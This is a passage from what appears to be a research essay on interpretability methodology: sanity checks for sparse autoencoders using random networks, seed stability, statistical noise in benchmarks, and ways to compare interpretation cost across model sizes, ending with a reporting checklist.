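An experiment can treat every network equally and still use a score that partly reflects the method. One way to check is to apply the method to an untrained network. In the automated vision study, an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate.

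Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
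| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights, before any training |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embeddings |
| Control | The trained model, but with a new random input vector every time a token appears |

The team used the same procedure for every version. Each SAE had 32 active features per token and was 64 times as wide as the residual stream, so larger models had larger dictionaries, unlike in suites with fixed dictionary widths. In the main experiments, the team trained each SAE on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random features from each SAE, and the team scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the judging model ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing would score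 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. On reconstruction measures, the trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other than to the control. The team repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens and got similar results.

A random network can do this well because it still gives a word a consistent representation. For example, in one layer of the untrained 6.9B model, an SAE feature activated on the word "papers", and Llama described it correctly. Such features are readable, but the structure they capture was already in the text. The control lacks that structure because its tokens have no consistent vectors.

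Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, and the increase in untrained networks was similar to that in trained ones. A study that tested only trained models would miss this and might conclude that larger models are easier to understand. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to recognise from a description.

The gap between trained and randomised models also narrowed as they got larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 0.75 when trained and 0.65 when random, and a large model scores 0.85 and 0.83. The trained score rises by 0.10, but its lead over the random score falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The smaller lead would not prove that training produced less readable structure in the large model, because scores near 1 leave less room for a gap. The trained model's features may also be more sophisticated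 even when they are no easier to describe.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge.

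That baseline is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a learned component of 0.6 in any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, a score that changes so little when researchers restrict what an SAE can learn is a poor measure of how much extra compute improves the SAE. The score could stay flat as compute increased, even if the dictionary was still improving.

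### Measures that separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't prove that SAEs find learned structure in a trained model, not that SAEs find none. They also cite earlier studies in which automated scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A chess concept such as a fork involves several pieces, so a random network is less likely to preserve it from the input than to preserve a word.

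Their own alternative measures how many different tokens activate a feature. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. It generally stayed lower in the randomised models. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the control, whose features had no describable pattern. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and good descriptions.

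Another test is whether repeated SAE training produces the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting weights on both a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized one. A large share of the trained model's features appeared in nearly every run. The share was far smaller for the random model, although many of its features still had high description scores.

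### Repeat runs with different seeds

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, including an SAE's starting weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B from two seeds and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Two teams studying the model, each with a different one of these SAEs, would have published largely different lists of features.

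Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more precisely with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order. The team counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

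With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE had a larger effect. With a similar number of active features, an older type had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. If a study used different types for a small and a large model, a difference between the SAEs could therefore look like a difference between the models.

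Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, even when the team removed four of them for every stable one. These features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Although the individual features changed from run to run, together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time. The SAEs seem to divide this region differently depending on where they start, so a test that compares whole regions would show more agreement than one that matches individual features.

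Agreement between runs also depends on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between runs for an SAE on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is nearly as large as Llama 3 8B. But that SAE's dictionary had only 15 features and worked on whole sentences. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to every SAE on a model of that size. Researchers who give a larger model a larger dictionary should expect less agreement between runs, even if the model is no harder to understand.

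### Identifiable dictionaries

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable only if independent training runs give approximately the same feature directions and the same activity on each input, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that a stable dictionary of feature directions isn't sufficient, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features.

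This can happen when features that are active together point in similar directions, because the encoder can move activity from one to another with little effect on the reconstruction. To rule it out, Nelson and colleagues require

$$\left|\,\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2} - 1\,\right| \le \delta,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of feature activations and $\delta$ is small. The condition keeps directions that occur together close to perpendicular. Checking every possible combination of features would be impractical, so they require it only for combinations that the data produce. If the condition holds, the reconstruction error is low and features occur in varied enough combinations, they prove that two runs must nearly agree.

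They tested several designs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time:

| SAE | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Allows negative activity | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Also encourages the condition above | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Also uses a more powerful encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

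The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For the standard SAE, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active features match. Allowing negative activity raises this to about 31 but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Someone tracing a circuit with a standard SAE could therefore find that nearly half of the active features have no counterpart in a second run.

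On the real language model, the most accurate SAE was the least consistent, though it had been almost perfectly consistent on artificial data, where many of the theory's conditions hold. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulties explain the difference. They didn't vary the size of the language model, so their results can't show whether dictionaries become less identifiable as models grow.

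### How large a difference has to be

Researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if it is larger than the variation between runs would explain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with different evaluation seeds. The automated description score had a standard deviation of 0.004, so scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the score in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* is about as noisy, its rise of 0.014 after a hundredfold increase in training tokens could be due to chance.

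The figure of 0.016 covers only the noise in scoring, because the SAE was the same each time. Chanin also trained four slightly different SAE designs from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between designs that clearly exceeded the noise between seeds and between checkpoints. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the description score wasn't among the seven. On several other measures, a different design scored best for each seed. The designs were deliberately similar, and two models of very different sizes might differ by more.

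Suppose that researchers train $n$ SAEs on each of two models, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the two average scores is then unlikely to be chance if it exceeds

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $t$ is a standard statistical constant that depends on $n$. If $s$ is 0.02 (an invented value), the threshold is about 0.045 with three seeds per model, 0.029 with five and 0.019 with ten. Since all the SAEs can train on the same activations, the extra compute goes mostly into dictionary training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a cheaper way to find the stable features, predicting them from six statistics of a single run, but has tested this only on SAEs for Pythia-70M.

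Chanin's results make the reconstruction comparisons between models more credible than the comparisons of description scores. The gap of about five percentage points that Koriagin and colleagues found between two Qwen3 models is probably larger than the variation between SAE seeds. But repeating the SAE training can show only that those two models differ. Two models of the same size might also differ, so to attribute the difference to size, researchers would also need several subject models of each size, trained from different seeds.

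## Ways to normalise results by interpretation cost

Even with several networks of each size, researchers must decide what counts as the same effort on a small network and a large one. The table lists the main candidates. $N$ is the subject model's number of parameters, $D$ its pretraining tokens, $L$ its layers and $d$ its width. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $C$ is interpretation compute, and $S(M,E)$ is still the score on model $M$ at interpretation cost $E$.

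| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute budget | Same $C$ | What can a team with this budget learn about each model? |
| Equal features for the model's size | Same $F/N$, or same $F/(Ld)$ | How do the models compare when the dictionary grows in step with the model? |
| Equal share of pretraining compute | Same $C/(6ND)$ | What do developers get if they set aside a fixed share for interpretation? |
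| Cost to threshold | $E_\tau(M) = \min\{E : S(M,E) \ge \tau\}$ | How much does it take to understand each model to level $\tau$? |
| Whole cost curve | $S(M,E)$ for many values of $E$ | How do the returns to effort differ? |

### Equal budgets and proportional dictionaries

An equal budget is the easiest rule to apply. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of how well search methods recover known circuits, allows up to 30 minutes per instance on H100 graphics cards. Some of the methods stop earlier by their own rules, so the time used can differ even when the limit is the same.

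Methods given equal compute can also require very different amounts of other effort, such as labelling features. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) compares several sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same number of FLOPs for each. A Switch SAE had 32 times as many features to label as a standard SAE but reconstructed activations no better.

With a fixed compute budget, a team can train on fewer tokens when the model is larger. The compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Gemma 2 2B for a billion tokens would train one with the same number of features on the 9B model for only about 400 million. If the 9B CLT then did worse, the result would be useful to a team with that budget. A team with ten times as much compute might find that the 9B CLT does better, because the two CLTs can improve at different rates as compute increases.

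Scaling the dictionary with the model avoids giving the larger model too few features, but it requires a guess about how many concepts a larger model has. If a model is ten times as wide and ten times as deep, keeping features per dimension constant in every layer gives it 100 times as many features in total, and keeping features per parameter constant gives it 1,000 times as many. Nobody knows which is closer to the number of concepts the model has. Neither version accounts for training tokens, tuning or analyst hours, and neither applies to methods without a dictionary, such as activation patching.

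### One pair of budgets, several verdicts

Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for the two Gemma 2 models show how much the choice of rule matters. The models have 2.61 and 9.24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 and 8 trillion tokens, according to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). At six FLOPs per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.1 × 10²² and 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs.

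| Measure of effort on the CLT | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 9B relative to 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOPs | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 18 |
| FLOPs per parameter | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 5.1 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| Features per dimension per layer | 33 | 33 | 1.0 |
| Features per million parameters | 765 | 541 | 0.7 |

Depending on the measure, the 9B model received 18 times as much effort, five times as much, slightly more, the same amount, or less. Someone could use correct figures for the same two dictionaries to argue either that interpretation is falling behind, by quoting FLOPs per parameter, or that it is keeping up, by quoting the share of pretraining compute.

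Pretraining compute depends on decisions that have little to do with how hard the model is to interpret. Interpretation compute as a share of pretraining compute therefore varies with those decisions too, although it looks like the most natural of these measures because it compares two amounts of compute.

One such decision is how long to train. Developers often train small models on far more text than would minimise the loss for a given amount of compute, because the extra text improves the model without increasing the compute needed to run it. *Gemma 2* implies that the compute-optimal amount for a 2B model is about 50 billion tokens, a fortieth of what the model received. If Google DeepMind had stopped there, the same CLT would have taken the equivalent of 48% of pretraining compute instead of 1.2%.

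Another choice is whether to count the compute used to run the teacher, the larger model whose predictions both models were trained to imitate. The usual formula leaves it out. If the 27B version of Gemma 2 taught both models (the report links it only to the 9B model), adding its forward passes lowers the shares to about 0.27% for the 2B model and 0.79% for the 9B model. The 9B model's share is then 2.9 times the 2B model's, instead of 1.3 times. The shares also depend on which parameters are counted. Without the teacher, excluding the embeddings, which make up nearly a quarter of the 2B model, gives shares of 1.6% and 1.7%.

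None of these measures accounts for differences in quality between the two dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for each but gave no reconstruction error or L0, so the CLT for the 9B model could be better or worse than the one for the 2B model. The table therefore can't show that a larger model takes more effort to understand equally well. To test that, researchers would have to choose a fixed level of quality and measure the effort needed to reach it for each model.

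### Cost to threshold

Cost to threshold is the least effort that reaches a stated score. Dodge and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary machine learning. They trained a small text classifier with 50 random settings and estimated that reaching 39.5% accuracy takes about 16 tries. They also estimated that matching the published score of one question-answering system takes 18 days on a graphics card, a budget not reported in the original paper.

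The most exact way to normalise by interpretation cost in interpretability uses mathematical proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, and counted the FLOPs each proof required.

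Without an explanation, proving anything about the model requires running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. An explanation lets the proof cover many inputs at once, but the proof must assume the worst about anything left unexplained.

| Proof | FLOPs | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
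| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Guaranteeing 70% accuracy takes about 2 million FLOPs, and guaranteeing 95% takes 16 times as many. The only one of these proofs that guarantees 99% runs every input, and it takes about 4 million times as much compute as the 95% proof.

A wrong explanation can't score well on this measure, because a proof based on it would guarantee very little. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply the method to mechanistic explanations from any source, and that a good explanation improves the trade-off between guarantee strength and proof length.

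Proof length, measured in FLOPs, counts the compute needed to check an explanation but not the work of finding it, which for Gross and colleagues included devising 102 proof strategies. They also found that small unexplained terms accumulate. Assuming the worst case for each one soon makes the guarantee worthless, even when the actual errors are tiny. The method therefore can't yet be used to compare two language models.

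With ordinary scores, the estimated compute needed to reach a threshold is very sensitive to noise, because the curves of score against compute are so flat. On Gao and colleagues' curve for GPT-4, reaching a reconstruction error of 0.25 takes about 4 millionths of pretraining compute and reaching 0.24 takes about 8 millionths, so a measurement error of 0.01 can double the estimate.

Description scores are worse. For the Qwen3-8B dictionaries whose scores barely changed when training tokens increased a hundredfold, the amount of training needed to reach any score in that range is uncertain by a factor of around a hundred.

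The threshold also has to be too high for an untrained SAE to reach. Chanin tested how well a handful of SAE features can classify text. A trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.86 and one with random weights scored 0.74, so an SAE would need no training to reach a threshold of 0.70. On two other benchmark scores, which depend on deleting selected features, more training sometimes made the result worse, so the SAE trained with the least compute could look like the best.

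A method can also reach the threshold on one score and still do poorly on others. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability scores and how well their features steered the model was only about 0.3. Researchers who care about steering should therefore set the threshold on a steering score.

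### Cost elasticity

Economists use elasticity to describe how strongly one quantity responds to another. Cost elasticity is the percentage rise in cost to threshold for each 1% rise in parameters. For two models it is approximately

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(C_2/C_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the compute needed to reach the same score on each. An elasticity of 1 means that a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to understand equally well.

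Interpretation compute can be compared with pretraining compute, which is about $6ND$ FLOPs for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. If developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, pretraining compute grows with $N^2$, so its elasticity is 2. If interpretation compute has an elasticity of 1.5, a model 100 times larger takes 1,000 times as much interpretation compute but 10,000 times as much pretraining compute, so interpretation becomes a smaller share of the total. Its share grows if its elasticity is above 2.

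For the two Gemma 2 models, pretraining compute has an elasticity of 2.1, because tokens rose slightly faster than parameters. If the two CLTs were equally good, their elasticity would be 2.3. It would be 0.7 if both models' CLTs had the same number of features and training tokens. Since the researchers' choices of features and tokens can put the figure above or below 2, a real estimate requires dictionaries that reach the same score.

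Gao and colleagues' exponent for fully trained SAEs on GPT-4 shows what such an estimate would depend on. Compute grows roughly with $n^{1.65}$ times the model's width, where $n$ is the number of features. Suppose that the number of features needed for a given error grows with $N^a$, and that width and depth each grow with $N^{1/3}$. Leaving out the compute for running the subject model, the elasticity for an SAE on one layer is

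$$\varepsilon \approx 1.65\,a + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

This reaches 2 when $a$ is about 1, meaning the number of features needed grows in proportion to the parameters. For SAEs on every layer, the growing depth adds another third, so the break-even value of $a$ is about 0.8. Gao and colleagues' comparison across model sizes implies that $a$ is above zero, but they did not fit a value for it. We would learn more about how interpretation compute grows from measuring $a$ than from most of the published totals.

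The elasticity may depend on the threshold chosen. Error also fell more slowly on the larger models as the team added features, so the gap in features needed widens as the required error gets lower, which raises the elasticity. On the invented crossing curves, the elasticity instead falls as the required score rises. If the large model there has ten times as many parameters as the small one, the elasticity is 0.4 for a score of 0.60, zero for 0.70 and −0.6 for 0.75. An elasticity should therefore be reported with its threshold, method and range of model sizes.

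### The whole curve

Publishing scores at several budgets lets readers choose their own budget or threshold. A common way to summarise the curve is to fit

$$S(M,E) = S^* - b\,E^{-c},$$

where $S^*$ is the limit, $b$ sets how far below it the model starts, and $c$ is the slope, meaning how quickly extra effort closes the gap. Two models can then differ in any of the three. Since limits are hard to extrapolate, it is safer to compare slopes and scores within the tested range.

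Few teams would want to train dozens of dictionaries only to draw a curve. Dodge and colleagues' expected best score needs no extra runs, because researchers can calculate it from the tuning runs they already have. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves that their estimate is too low on average and gives a corrected one. With $B$ runs sorted from the lowest score $V_{(1)}$ to the highest $V_{(B)}$, the expected best of $n$ is

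$$\sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,V_{(j)}.$$

Suppose three dictionaries score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The corrected estimate for the best of three is 0.80, while the original formula gives 0.77 because it can count the same run more than once. In one simulation with 25 runs per classifier, this error was large enough to reverse a ranking. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so if a team trains thirty dictionaries on a small model and three on a large one, the original formula will underestimate the large model's result more.

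Reducing a curve to one number brings the choice of budget back in another form. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score is the area under that curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,$$

where $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections and $f$ is how faithfully it reproduces the behaviour. This stops researchers from choosing the one circuit size that flatters their method.

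However, half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which are much too large to read. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range. The measure works well for comparing methods on the same model, as Mueller and colleagues do. But when models differ in size, 1% of the larger one is more connections to read.

The area under a cost curve would also depend on the range of budgets. For the crossing curves, averaging over budgets from 10 to 100 (on a logarithmic scale) puts the small model ahead by about 0.01. Extending the range to 1,000 puts the large model ahead by about 0.02. Plotting both curves would show readers why the ranking changes.

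### Compute and analyst hours together

So far the costs in these examples have been compute. To include analyst hours, researchers can convert everything into money:

$$\text{total} = p_C \times \text{card-hours} + p_H \times \text{analyst hours},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_H$ are the prices per hour. Take the estimates of 210 and 3,844 H100 hours for the two Gemma CLTs, and suppose that an analyst then traces 25 circuits in each model at four hours per circuit, or 100 hours in all. The prices below are illustrative.

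| Price of an H100 hour | Price of an analyst hour | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $100 | $10,525 | $19,610 | 1.9 |
| $10 | $50 | $7,100 | $43,440 | 6.1 |

The ratio was 18 when counting only compute. It falls to between 2 and 6 here because reading the circuits takes the same time on both models. It would rise again if circuits in the 9B model took longer to read.

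Converting compute and analyst hours to money is useful for planning a project, but prices vary between countries and from year to year, and a university with no budget for graphics cards can't turn spare analyst hours into compute. A scientific comparison is better if it reports compute and analyst hours separately and leaves the conversion to the reader.

Often no conversion is necessary. If one study used less compute and fewer hours than another, it was cheaper at any prices. Otherwise, researchers can give the exchange rate at which the answer changes. Suppose that one study took 500 card-hours and 20 analyst hours, and another took 100 card-hours and 60 analyst hours. They cost the same when

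$$500 + 20r = 100 + 60r,$$

which gives $r = 10$. The first study is cheaper if an analyst hour is worth more than ten card-hours. At $2.50 and $100 it is worth forty, and at $10 and $50 it is worth five, so the two rows of prices in the table would rank these studies differently.

### One-off costs, tuning and failures

The table charged the whole CLT to 25 circuits. More questions would spread that cost further, while failed attempts and tuning runs push the other way. If $U$ is the one-off cost including tuning, $A$ is the number of questions attempted, $v$ is the cost of each attempt and $q$ is the share that succeed, then

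$$\text{cost per useful answer} = \frac{U}{qA} + \frac{v}{q}.$$

For the 9B model, a paper might divide 3,844 card-hours among 1,000 questions and report about 4 card-hours and 4 analyst hours per question. If the team had trained the CLT at five sparsity settings, close to the average number for *Gemma Scope*, and a quarter of the attempts gave satisfying insight, as on Claude 3.5 Haiku, each useful answer would take about 77 card-hours and 16 analyst hours. Both sets of figures would be accurate, but the second gives a much better idea of what another team would need.

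A few papers and benchmarks already separate one-off costs from repeated ones:

- *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, lists 152 minutes of setup and 110 minutes per SAE for Gemma 2 2B on a consumer graphics card. A team that tests one SAE needs 262 minutes, and a team that tests ten needs about 125 minutes for each. These figures cover the testing and leave out the training of the SAEs.
- *Circuit Insights* (2025), which presents a method for analysing features, reports about 5 card-hours for collecting activations and 8 more for every 1,000 features. That is about 3.5 minutes per feature for a hundred features and half a minute for ten thousand. The transcoders came from *Gemma Scope*, so their training was a one-off cost that somebody else had paid.
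- *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) puts the whole project at about 200 card-hours, including preliminary experiments that don't appear in the paper. It used 1,188 training runs for its main tests, with between 52 and 96 for each combination of model and task.

The last of these is a good example of how to count unpublished work, but comparing model sizes would also require a separate total for each subject model. The team covered every layer, so deeper models took more runs, which a single total doesn't show.

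Dividing training compute by the number of questions asked can favour whichever model is more popular. If people asked 18 times as many questions about Gemma 2 9B as about the 2B model, the compute for the two CLTs would be the same per question. Compute per question is a reasonable way to judge whether the larger CLT was worth training, but the extra questions would not make the 9B model easier to understand. When comparing models, it makes sense to assume the same number of questions for both and to show the result for a few different numbers.

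Tuning is harder to assign to one model. A team might try twenty settings on a small model and then reuse the best one on a large model. Counting all twenty runs toward the small model alone would understate the work behind the large model's result, so shared tuning should appear as a separate item. Dodge and colleagues also note that nobody can measure how much past experience went into the settings for a well-known model. GPT-2, for example, has benefited from years of other people's trial and error.

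Researchers also need to define what counts as a failure. If they drop a question after ten minutes because the graph looks messy, they may forget to count it as an attempt. Listing the questions before looking at either model would prevent this, and would also stop them from choosing easier questions for one model.

### Feasibility and changing costs

A normalised figure can hide whether anyone has enough compute to do the work. Madsen and colleagues expect their layer of named concepts, about 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, to fall below 1% at the scale of the largest models. For a developer, 1% adds little to the compute already used for training. But 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is 10²⁴ FLOPs, or over 550,000 hours on an H100 at half speed. Outside researchers who wanted to use that much compute to check the developer's work would have no such training budget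 to draw on.

This objection is right, and printing the absolute figure beside the share would address it. A regulator deciding what to require of developers may care about the share, while an academic group choosing a model to study needs the absolute figure.

The price of interpreting a model goes out of date quickly, and so does the FLOP count when methods improve. The other common objection is that this makes recording them pointless. However, the ratio between two models should last longer, because a method that is ten times as efficient on both leaves it unchanged.

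But improvements don't always help both models equally. Sparse kernels, for example, save more on deeper models. At best, they would lower the ratio between the two Gemma CLTs from 18 to about 11, and the elasticity from 2.3 to 1.9, which is below pretraining's 2.1. An elasticity therefore depends on the state of the method when it was measured as much as on the models.

Cost estimates are more useful when they include the quantities behind them. Ameisen and colleagues reported the number of features and tokens along with the FLOPs, so their estimates can be recalculated for different settings or better software. A single figure in dollars or GPU-hours would be of little use by now. If every new method were also run on the same small open model, researchers could compare interpretation costs across years, much as economists use a fixed basket of goods to compare prices.

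### A reporting checklist

Only 14% of the papers in Dodge and colleagues' survey gave a running time, and 10% gave the number of tuning runs. A paper that compares how well people can understand small and large networks should give, for each subject model:

- its parameters with and without embeddings, its pretraining tokens, and any teacher model it learned from;
- the size, training tokens, L0 and reconstruction error of each dictionary, and the layers it covers;
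- interpretation compute in FLOPs, divided into collecting activations, training dictionaries, tracing and labelling, with the hardware and card-hours alongside;
- tuning runs and abandoned experiments, with any that served several models listed separately;
- dictionaries and software that came from other teams, with their original cost if known;
- analyst hours for engineering, reading and checking, and the names and versions of any AI agents that did part of the work;
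- the number of questions attempted, how the researchers chose them, and how many gave a useful answer;
- scores at three or more budgets, with the variation between seeds and the score of a random baseline;
- the budget, share or threshold that the comparison holds equal, and whether the ranking changes under another rule.
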